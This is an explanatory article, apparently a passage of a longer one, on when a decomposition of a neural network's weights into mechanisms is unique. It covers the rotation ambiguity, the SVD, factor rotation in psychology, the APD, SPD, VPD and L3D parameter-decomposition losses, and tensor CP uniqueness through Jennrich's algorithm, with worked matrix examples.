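# When the decomposition of a neural network's parameters into mechanisms is unique

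## Why a set of weights can be split in many ways

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and whatever the network has learned is stored in them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. One approach, parameter decomposition, writes the trained weights as a sum of parts. Each part is a candidate for one mechanism, meaning a piece of the learned computation that does one job and is used on some inputs but not others. But the same weights can be written as a sum in many ways, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, so we can learn about the network from the parts only if some further condition picks out one set of them.

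There are still good reasons to try to split the weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), who introduced an early method for doing so in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but far too long, and that single neurons tend to serve several unrelated functions. They would prefer to find, for example, the one vector in the space of all the weights that stores the fact that the sky is blue. That vector might involve many neurons in several layers, yet deleting it should change nothing on inputs where the colour of the sky does not matter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add the practical reason that someone who knows which weights do what can edit a model with predictable results. They also concede that the weights, taken as one long vector, have no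 "obvious decomposition into parts".

### Weight matrices and rank-one matrices

A layer of a neural network turns a vector x, which is a list of numbers, into another vector Wx, where W is a table of weights called a weight matrix. To compute each number in Wx, the layer multiplies the entries in one row of W by the matching entries of x and adds the results. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), written diag(3, 1), turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂). Networks usually apply a simple nonlinear function between one matrix and the next, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

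The simplest weight matrices are the rank-one matrices, which have the form u vᵀ, where u and v are nonzero vectors and the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Given an input x, such a matrix outputs u multiplied by the number v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …. If x is perpendicular to v, this number is zero and the matrix contributes nothing on that input. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed. The rank is at most the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller.

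Interpretability researchers like rank-one matrices because each is easy to interpret as taking in one piece of information and putting out another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a component of a weight matrix by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the inputs on which it is active. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A parameter component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights, so it can combine subcomponents from different matrices. Even one small matrix can be split in many ways, and most of what follows needs nothing larger.

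### Behaviour to weights, and weights to parts

A statistical model is identifiable if the evidence can determine its parameters, meaning that two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives this standard definition and uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

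Two different questions about uniqueness in neural networks are easily confused. The first is whether a network's behaviour, meaning its output on every possible input, determines its weights. The second is whether the weights, once known, determine one set of parts.

Whether a network's behaviour determines its weights varies from network to network, even within one architecture. In a network of two matrices with no nonlinear step between them, multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse never changes the output, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in his notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). Nonlinear steps remove most of that freedom. Two changes always preserve a ReLU network's function: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying everything entering a neuron by a positive number while dividing everything leaving it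 by the same number. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, if the input and every hidden layer contain at least two units, there is a region of nonzero volume in weight space where the function determines the weights up to those two changes. The paper also constructs other regions where no neuron is superfluous, yet a continuous family of different weights computes the same function.

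Parameter decomposition starts with a trained network whose weights are already known, so nobody needs to infer them from its behaviour. Braun and colleagues require their components to sum to those weights. They note that this is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different weights may produce the same behaviour. Even if the behaviour did fix every entry of W, there would still be many ways to write W as a sum.

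### The rotation ambiguity

Take a matrix of rank k and write it as a sum of k rank-one parts, u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ. Put the write directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read directions as the columns of a matrix V. The sum is then the product UVᵀ. Now choose any invertible k-by-k matrix R. Since R times R⁻¹ is the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, one can insert the pair in the middle:

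W = UVᵀ = U(RR⁻¹)Vᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ).

The columns of UR are new write directions, each a mixture of the old ones. The rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ are new read directions, mixed to compensate for the change in the write directions, so the parts still sum to exactly W. Conversely, any two ways of writing W with k parts differ by some such R. This freedom is called the rotation ambiguity, after the case where R is a rotation, but R can be any invertible matrix.

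A small example is 2I, the matrix that doubles its input. Write e₁ for (1, 0) and e₂ for (0, 1). Then

2I = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + 2e₂e₂ᵀ,

and also

2I = (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

The second line can be checked by multiplying out its two products. The first has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the off-diagonal entries cancel when the two are added. In the first split, each part handles one coordinate, so an analyst given this split would report two separate channels. In the second split, one part reads the sum of the coordinates and the other reads their difference, so an analyst would report a circuit for totals and a circuit for contrasts.

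The two splits also differ in what happens when a part is deleted. On the input (1, 0), deleting 2e₁e₁ᵀ from the first split gives an output of zero, while deleting (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ from the second gives (1, −1). Both splits sum to the same matrix, which gives (2, 0) on this input, so no measurement on the intact matrix can distinguish between them.

The parts need not be perpendicular to each other either. The obvious way to write diag(3, 1) is 3e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, but it is equally true that

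diag(3, 1) = (3, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + (3, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ.

In this split, the first product has rows (3, −3) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). The matrix R that converts the obvious split into this one has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it is a shear, not a rotation.

In general, this freedom is the choice of an invertible k-by-k matrix, which has k² entries. Of these, k only stretch a write direction while shrinking the matching read direction, which leaves each part u vᵀ unchanged. The remaining k² − k change the parts. For a matrix of rank 100, that means 9,900 adjustable numbers, and every setting of them reproduces the weights exactly. Cao and colleagues conclude that the weights alone do not determine which components are mechanisms the model uses, so they also use the model's activations to narrow the choice.

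### What the singular value decomposition settles

The standard way to choose a split in linear algebra is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes W as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where all the vectors have length one, the write directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the read directions. The positive numbers σ are the singular values, and each measures how strongly its part acts. Every matrix has such a decomposition. Perpendicularity imposes k(k − 1)/2 conditions on the write directions and the same number on the read directions. The total, k² − k, equals the number of degrees of freedom in the choice of split. If the singular values all differ, the parts are unique. For diag(3, 1), the SVD gives 3e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ and excludes the sheared split, whose directions are not perpendicular.

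The method fails for 2I because both splits consist of perpendicular parts of strength 2. Both are therefore singular value decompositions, as is the split along any other pair of perpendicular directions. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, show why this happens. A rotation confined to directions with equal singular values commutes with the diagonal matrix of singular values, so it can cancel with its inverse on the other side.

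Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause a similar problem. The matrix diag(2.001, 2) has singular directions along the coordinate axes, while the matrix with rows (2, 0.001) and (0.001, 2) has them along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Changing each entry by at most 0.001 is therefore enough to rotate the singular directions by 45 degrees.

Several groups have used singular vectors to identify mechanisms. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to attention heads, sub-units of a layer that move information between positions, in the image-and-text model CLIP. It interprets the singular vectors as the directions a head reads from and writes to. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) argue that singular vectors "isolate independent computational units" within a head or layer. For each singular direction, they learn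 a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. They find that a small subset of directions closely reproduces a model's behaviour on tasks such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. This is decent evidence that the behaviour depends on a small subspace, but much weaker evidence about the individual directions, because the search only scales singular directions and doesn't test whether another split of the same matrix would need fewer.

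A network's mechanisms need not be perpendicular. Suppose the layer in the earlier example, diag(3, 1), only ever receives multiples of (1, 0) and multiples of (1, 1). On (1, 0), the sheared split needs only its first part, because the second part's output is proportional to x₂, which is zero. On (1, 1), it needs only its second part, because the first part's output is proportional to x₁ − x₂, which is also zero. The singular value decomposition needs both of its parts on (1, 1). If a mechanism is something that is in use on some inputs and idle on others, the sheared parts are the better candidates here, and the singular value decomposition cannot find them because it is computed from the weights alone.

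Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the scale of each neuron's output, which can be changed without changing the network's function. Suppose a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) receives the outputs x₁ and x₂ of two ReLU neurons. Its stronger singular part depends on x₁ + x₂ and its weaker one on x₁ − x₂. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function the same, but the matrix now has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). In terms of the original x₁ and x₂, its stronger part now depends on about 0.87x₁ + x₂ and its weaker part on about 4.6x₁ − x₂, so the same function has been split into different supposed mechanisms.

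The singular value decomposition will find a matrix's mechanisms if they have perpendicular read directions, perpendicular write directions and distinct strengths. Assuming that they do requires justification, and superposition is a well-known reason to doubt it. In superposition, a layer represents more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction in the layer's activity) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this arrangement in small trained networks. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains.

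A decomposition into perpendicular parts returns at most two parts for a two-by-two matrix, even if the network uses three mechanisms there. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. They compare their method to a singular value decomposition with more parts than the rank, where the parts are chosen by their effects later in the network. Allowing extra parts creates more ways to split the matrix. For example, if p₁, p₂ and p₃ are unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, then 2I = 4/3 (p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + p₃p₃ᵀ), and this still holds if we rotate all three vectors by the same angle. A single part can also be split into scaled copies of itself, as when 3e₁e₁ᵀ becomes e₁e₁ᵀ + 2e₁e₁ᵀ.

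### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists encountered the rotation ambiguity in the 1930s, when Louis Leon Thurstone extended factor analysis to several factors. Factor analysis is a method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden quantities. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of students sitting an exam with many questions. Two factors may approximate the table of marks, and after a suitable rotation an analyst might recognise one as linguistic ability and the other as mathematical ability. The table is again approximately a product UVᵀ, where U contains the students' abilities and V contains how much each question draws on each ability, so R and R⁻¹ can be inserted between U and Vᵀ as before.

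Charles Spearman and many others objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise by proving that if the hidden factors follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), all rotations fit the data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this by counting. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and its covariances, which measure how pairs of variables vary together. Ten measurements have 55 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of the matrix that mixes ten factors into ten measurements. Shalizi asks "how on Earth can we interpret" the factors if rotating them has no consequences.

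Practitioners continued to rotate their factors. Thurstone had proposed preferring rotations with "simple structure", in which many of the loadings (the numbers linking measurements to factors) are zero. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which each measurement depends on at most one factor, as perfect simple structure. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published Varimax, which is still the most popular automatic way to find a rotation with simple structure. Rohe and Zeng ran it on a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in them. When they plotted the leading principal components, which a singular value decomposition gives directly, the points formed streaks that didn't line up with the axes. Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes, so that each article loaded on few components.

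The newspaper example is directly relevant to weights. The singular value decomposition gave a set of axes for that data, but they missed the visible structure. Rohe and Zeng argue that the old practice of rotating factors worked because real factors are usually not Gaussian, so the data support some rotations better than others. Spearman's objection therefore holds if the factors are Gaussian but fails if they are not.

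### Which ambiguities do harm

Some differences between decompositions do not matter. Reordering the parts leaves each part unchanged, and doubling u while halving v, or reversing the sign of both, leaves the matrix u vᵀ the same. A decomposition is essentially unique when any two solutions differ only in the order, scale and sign of their parts. Likewise, "identifiable" will mean determined by the stated data and assumptions, up to these differences. Hyvärinen and colleagues allow the same relaxation, reasoning that an arbitrary scale is not usually considered a problem.

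Rotation differs from the other indeterminacies because it mixes the old parts to make new ones. Relabelling cannot turn "first coordinate" and "second coordinate" into "sum" and "difference", and a true description of one pair does not hold for the other. Kanavati and colleagues rank rotation as the worst indeterminacy and call the others trivial in comparison.

The rotation ambiguity comes from how the problem is posed, so a better optimiser would not remove it. If someone trains U and V by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step until UVᵀ matches W, different random starts will usually end at different parts, each with practically zero error. Every one of those endpoints is a perfect solution, and only a change to the problem can rule any of them out. Results can also differ from run to run when the criteria do single out one best answer but the search sometimes gets stuck on a worse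 one. In that case the parts are identifiable, and the remedy is a better search. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any method of estimating it.

Agreement between runs can be misleading in the same way. Kanavati and colleagues note that singular values that are equal in theory are seldom exactly equal in a computer, so a solver may return the same arbitrary rotation every time. For example, a program may return e₁ and e₂ for the matrix 2I on every run, but that choice comes from the program rather than the matrix.

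## How parameter decomposition methods define a mechanism

Parameter decomposition methods try to remove the rotation ambiguity by identifying which parts of the weights a network needs on each input. Overlapping teams developed three of these methods, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, April 2026). Each paper lists properties that a good set of parts should have, instead of starting from a full definition of a mechanism. It turns the list into a loss, a number that training minimises, and treats the parts with the lowest loss as the network's mechanisms. The mechanisms are therefore unique only if the loss has one lowest point, and the way to judge each term in the loss is to see which rival sets of parts it penalises.

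### Sums, top-k selection and low rank

Braun and colleagues built APD on three criteria. Parameter faithfulness means that the components must sum to the network's weights. Minimality means that the network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and simplicity means that each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible.

The parameter faithfulness loss is the squared distance between θ, the vector of all the network's weights, and the sum of the components, P₁ + … + P_C. Every exact split has zero loss, so this term alone leaves all of the rotation ambiguity. It also leaves further ambiguity, because any C − 1 vectors, even random ones, can belong to an exact split if the last component is θ minus their sum. The term does rule out components that reproduce the network's outputs but sum to different weights.

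For minimality, APD runs the network twice on each input. The first run estimates how much the output would change without each component. The estimate, called an attribution, comes from the gradient, meaning the rate at which each output changes as each weight changes. APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network on their sum alone, and penalises any difference from the original output. (In practice it picks the largest attributions across a batch of inputs, so k is an average.)

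When the layer diag(3, 1) receives only multiples of (1, 0) and multiples of (1, 1), the sheared split from the previous section reproduces every output with k = 1. The split along the coordinate axes fails on (1, 1), where it needs both parts. With k = 2, both splits reproduce every output. This term can therefore resolve the rotation ambiguity only if the analyst chooses k well, and for a realistic network nobody knows the right k in advance.

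Even k = 1 allows the whole matrix as a single component, which the simplicity term is meant to exclude. Ideally, this term would add up the ranks of the matrices in every active component, giving a penalty of two on each input for the undivided matrix and one for the sheared split. Rank changes only in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power below one. This still leaves ties between splits of equal rank. It also shrinks the components, which works against the sum constraint. Because rank is defined for individual matrices, a computation spread over several layers can receive a larger penalty than the same computation in one layer. Braun and colleagues consider this a flaw, since they want to find the structure of the learned algorithm, not of the architecture.

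Parameter decomposition methods assume that a network's mechanisms, if it has any, add together linearly in weight space. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds outside toy models.

### The shortest description

The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest one. Suppose someone has to write down, for each input, which components the network used. With C components in the catalogue, naming one of them takes log₂ C bits. Recording how strongly each of its rank-one pieces acted takes another α bits per piece. The cost of describing one input is then

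L(x) = the sum, over the components active on x, of (log₂ C + α · rank),

where the rank of a component is its total over all the matrices. Minimality is the first half of this cost and simplicity is the second.

Under this formula, two rank-one pieces that are always active together belong in one component, because their description length is log₂ C + 2α as one component and 2 log₂ C + 2α as two. If they are only sometimes active together, merging them saves log₂ C whenever both are active but adds α whenever only one is, because the idle piece must be described too. At α = 0 everything merges into one component, which is θ itself, and as α grows without limit every component ends up with rank one. Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. So even in this ideal version, the network and its data determine at best one set of mechanisms for each value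 of α, rather than one set overall.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that they ultimately want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps, and that the length of a description of the weights is only a proxy for this. They say they "lack a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent.

### Causal importance and random masks

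APD needed a lot of memory, since each component was as large as the whole network, and its results depended heavily on k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses both problems. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents u vᵀ, possibly more of them than the rank of the matrix. Instead of using top-k selection, it trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay whole on that input. Otherwise, one can shrink it by any fraction up to 1 − g without much effect on the output, which means by up to 5 per cent if g is 0.95 and entirely if g is 0.

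SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so that m falls somewhere between g and 1. It then runs the network with the masked weights and penalises any change in the output. The full loss is

L = (sum constraint) + β₁ (error with every layer masked) + β₂ (error with one layer masked at a time) + β₃ (sum of all gᵖ).

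The one-layer version is there because masking everything at once makes training noisy.

On their own, the mask terms and the importance penalty exclude almost no splits. If g is 1 everywhere, the masks never vary and any exact split reproduces the output. With only the penalty, every g would fall to 0. Together they measure how few parts must stay while the others vary freely. In the diag(3, 1) layer, if the two kinds of input are equally common, the sheared split has a total importance of 1 on every input, while the coordinate split averages 1.5. The penalty also excludes splitting a part into scaled copies of itself. If 3e₁e₁ᵀ becomes e₁e₁ᵀ + 2e₁e₁ᵀ, both copies must stay whenever the original would, so their total importance is double the original's.

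It may seem simpler to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output survives. Here is a decomposition of diag(3, 1) that would pass that easier test:

A = (3, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ, B = (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ, C = −(3, 1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

The three matrices sum to diag(3, 1). On (1, 0), A alone gives the correct output, (3, 0). On (1, 1), B alone gives the correct output, (3, 1). So by the easier test this split needs one part per input, just like the sheared split. But on (1, 0), B and C also output (3, 1) and (−3, −1), which cancel only if both are kept or both are removed. Removing C but keeping B gives (6, 1). Random masks would almost never give B and C the same multiplier, so the output would be wrong unless both are marked as important on (1, 0). Marking them raises the average importance from 1 to 2, so the sheared split scores better.

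Braun and colleagues had already defined an inactive component in this stricter way, as one that can be removed fully or partly, in any combination with other inactive components. APD could only estimate whether its components met the definition, whereas SPD trains on it directly. VPD adopts the same requirement under the name mechanistic faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that without it, one could invent a separate component for every training input, add one more to make them sum to the network's parameters, and get a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The requirement also lets explanations be combined. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

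SPD does not need APD's penalty on singular values, because its subcomponents have rank one from the start. However, it does not uniquely determine subcomponents that the network always uses together. For example, if the matrix 2I receives inputs from all over the plane, each of its rotated splits has a total importance of 2 on nearly every input, so the loss does not distinguish between them. In one of the SPD paper's toy models, the method splits an output matrix into 50 subcomponents that are all active together, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark that these "need not align with any particular basis". They treat the 50 subcomponents as one component of rank 50, which is well defined even though the split into subcomponents is not.

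The SPD paper acknowledges that the criteria can conflict, so it weights each one by a judgement of how much it matters and takes the decomposition with the best total. The paper argues that any β₃ above zero is enough to make the desired decomposition the best one in an idealised case, where training is free of noise and idle mechanisms have exactly no effect. In a real network, idle mechanisms usually have small effects, so which decomposition is best can depend on β₃.

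### Worst-case masks, a remainder and a frequency penalty

Random masks can miss rare combinations of parts whose removal changes the output a lot. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded parts each push some output by 1, half of them up and half of them down. Random masks typically change that output by about 3, but removing only the parts that push down changes it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models on random masks alone, they could find masks that made the outputs worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that change the output most, and penalises the resulting error.

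An unlimited search would exclude too much. In superposition, idle mechanisms contribute small amounts of noise that normally average out, but a search tailored to a single input could always make the noise add up. VPD therefore uses one set of values for a whole batch of inputs during evaluation. During training, it uses a scheme that takes less compute, carrying the values over from batch to batch and improving them three times per training step. In practice, then, "removable in any combination" means removable in any combination that a search of limited strength finds, so the result also depends on the strength of the search.

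VPD also handles the sum differently. For each weight matrix W, it defines a remainder equal to W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to W. It sets the remainder's causal importance to zero, which exposes the remainder to every random and worst-case mask, and it penalises the remainder's size. This excludes decompositions that leave part of the computation in the remainder. A nonzero remainder is sometimes unavoidable, because VPD gives each 768-by-768 query matrix (one of the matrices that determine which earlier words a layer attends to) only 512 rank-one subcomponents, which cannot sum to a matrix of full rank.

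The last addition deals with two mechanisms that share a write direction. Suppose the input to the matrix (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ is e₁ half the time and e₂ the other half. One could keep the matrix as a single subcomponent or split it into (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 0)(0, 1)ᵀ. Either way, exactly one subcomponent is important on each input, so SPD's loss is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice in some subcomponents, which took part in two unrelated computations depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or opposite to it.

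VPD breaks the tie with a frequency penalty. If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than s. Over 1,000 inputs, this expression is about 9,970 for the single subcomponent in the example and about 8,970 for the two halves together, so the penalty favors the split. The justification is again description length. An error in a subcomponent does harm each time the network uses it, so frequently used subcomponents need more bits of precision, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of s. However, the VPD paper reports that the choice of formula owed much to trial and error.

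The frequency penalty favours splitting a subcomponent, while the importance penalty discourages it whenever an input would need both halves. With the coefficients in the VPD paper, splitting a subcomponent that is important on 1,000 inputs in a batch into two equal halves lowers the combined penalty only if fewer than about 8 per cent of those inputs need both. Different coefficients would change this threshold, so whether such a subcomponent counts as one mechanism or two depends partly on the analyst's choice of coefficients.

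With the coefficients filled in, the whole loss is

L = 0.5 (worst-case error) + 0.5 (random-mask error) + 0.0002 (importance) + 0.0001 (frequency) + 10⁷ (size of the remainder).

Bushnaq and colleagues regard only some of this as essential. They treat two ideas as central, that a network splits into sparsely used vectors that sum to its weights, and that one finds out which vectors an input needs by removing the others. They also consider it central that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. They say they are not confident that any of the loss terms is the best choice, and they think parameter decomposition methods will probably need further improvement. They believe later versions of VPD will resemble it "in spirit" even if key parts need rethinking. A proof of uniqueness for this exact loss would therefore be of limited interest, but one that depended only on the sum, sparse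 use and free removal would apply to the whole family of methods.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small language model they had trained. It has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between vectors and tokens (words or pieces of words). They decomposed the 24 matrices outside those tables, six per layer, into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 of these were "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The second layer had 848 alive subcomponents, while the first and last had more than 3,400 each.

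At each position in a text, an average of 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero. That is about nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. If the importances are right, the network uses only a small part of its weights at a time, which is the condition for learning something about the parts from their patterns of use.

In VPD, the function that predicts the importances is a single eight-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at once. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the network under study. A function of that size could make a poor decomposition look good by picking whatever combination of parts gives the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say it would be trivial to train for near-perfect outputs from the selected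 parts alone, and that such outputs would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the computation. They therefore rely on tests in which the unselected parts vary.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several ranks or several layers, and therefore several subcomponents. In the SPD experiments the authors knew the right groups in advance. For VPD they wrote a clustering procedure based on the same description length as before. It rounds every importance to 0 or 1 and counts a group as active whenever any of its members is. With k groups, the total cost is the sum, over the groups, of

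(number of positions where the group is active) × (log₂ k + α · number of members).

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually one of the few pairs that lower the objective most. Some randomness in the choice helps it escape local minima. It continues until a single group remains, then returns to the grouping at which merging stopped reducing the objective.

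For two subcomponents that are active equally often, let c be the fraction of one's active positions at which the other is active too. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups, an α of 6.6 merges pairs that coincide more than half the time, and an α of 60 merges only pairs that coincide more than about 90 per cent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully. They also note that the procedure compares importances only at the same position in the text. Some mechanisms match a word at one position with a word at another, and their two halves might never be active at the same position.

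The groups were rarely used, because most subcomponents were found to be interpretable on their own. Interpreting subcomponents individually is risky when they belong to one matrix and are always active together, since only their sum is well defined.

### Sparse gradients instead of a sum

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) looks for directions in weight space without requiring them to sum to the weights. The method, published in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025), compares the network's output on one input with a reference, the output on another input chosen at random. It then computes the gradient of the distance between the two outputs. This gradient is a vector g with one entry per weight, and it shows which small changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from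 it.

L3D learns a set of low-rank directions such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient g for any input. One learned matrix, V_in, converts g into a list of coordinates, one per direction. L3D keeps the largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and a second matrix, V_out, converts the result back into a gradient ĝ. The columns of V_out are the directions, each with its length fixed at one. The loss is the relative error ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖.

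This loss excludes directions that mix the gradients of unrelated inputs, since reconstructing each gradient would then take more directions. It leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, as Chrisman and colleagues point out, and the length carries no information. For a subcomponent u vᵀ, by contrast, the sum constraint fixes the sign and size of the matrix as a whole. One also cannot delete an L3D direction from the network, only move the weights along it by a chosen amount and see which outputs change.

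L3D and SPD can disagree even on the layer diag(3, 1). If the distance is the squared error, the gradient for an input x and a reference y is 2(Wx − y)xᵀ, a rank-one matrix that reads along x. The directions that rebuild these gradients most sparsely therefore read along the two kinds of input, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sheared split instead reads along (1, −1) and (0, 1), each perpendicular to one kind of input. Changing the strength of the sheared part (3, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ affects the output only for multiples of (1, 0), whereas a change that reads along (1, 0) affects it for both kinds. The difference disappears when the two kinds of input are perpendicular.

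Gradients also describe only small changes, and removing part of the network is a large change. Chrisman and colleagues rely on evidence that gradients often predict larger effects reasonably well, but list this as an unresolved limitation. When they decomposed one attention block of a small language model into 100 directions, the relative error was 40 per cent. They suggest 100 directions may have been too few.

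## When a three-way array has only one decomposition

A matrix of rank two or more can always be split into rank-one parts in more than one way, but several matrices built from the same parts in different proportions usually determine those parts. Stacking these matrices gives an array with three indices, and theorems from the 1970s give conditions under which such an array has only one decomposition. These theorems do not apply directly to a weight matrix, which has only two indices, but a record of when the network uses each part can supply the third.

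### Tensors and the CP decomposition

Here, a tensor is an array of numbers with three or more indices. A three-index tensor T has entries Tᵢⱼₖ, and fixing the last index at k gives a matrix Tₖ, called a slice. A rank-one three-index tensor has entries aᵢbⱼcₖ, where a, b and c are nonzero vectors. Each slice is therefore the same rank-one matrix a bᵀ multiplied by cₖ.

A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of the fewest possible rank-one tensors, and that number of parts, r, is the tensor's rank. (CP stands for "canonical polyadic".) Put the vectors a₁, …, aᵣ side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and do the same for B and C. Slice k is then

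Tₖ = A Dₖ Bᵀ,

where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix holding the weights of the r parts in that slice, which are the entries in row k of C. So every slice is a sum of the same r rank-one matrices, and only the weights change.

Chemists use this uniqueness to analyze mixtures. They shine light of many wavelengths on a mixture and measure what it emits at each wavelength. This gives a matrix in which each compound contributes one rank-one part, the outer product of its absorption and emission spectra. The rotation problem leaves the spectra ambiguous if there is only one sample. The matrices from several samples with the same compounds in different concentrations form a tensor. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) mentions that chemists can recover the pure spectra and the concentrations from this tensor.

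### Jennrich's algorithm

Two slices can be enough. The method for finding the parts from them usually goes under the name of the statistician Robert Jennrich. Suppose that A and B are invertible r-by-r matrices, and that every part has a nonzero weight in the first slice. Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first cancels B:

T₂T₁⁻¹ = A D₂ Bᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹ D₁⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. By the formula, each column of A is an eigenvector of T₂T₁⁻¹, and its eigenvalue is the ratio of that part's weights in the two slices. If these ratios all differ, the only eigenvectors are the columns of A and their multiples, so a standard eigenvector computation finds A. Multiplying T₁ on the left by A⁻¹ then leaves D₁Bᵀ, whose rows are the columns of B up to scale. Once A and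 B are known, the weights follow from linear equations.

For example, let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let B be the identity. Give the two parts weights 1 and 1 in the first slice and weights 1 and 2 in the second. The slices are then

T₁ = A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1),

T₂ = A diag(1, 2), with rows (1, 2) and (0, 2).

The inverse of T₁ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). This matrix sends (1, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (2, 2). Its eigenvectors are the columns of A, and its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are the weight ratios.

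The first slice also equals (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, and that slice alone gives no reason to prefer either split. But the second slice can't be built from these alternative parts. Only (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ contributes to the top row, and its weight would have to be 1 to give the top left entry and 2 to give the top right one.

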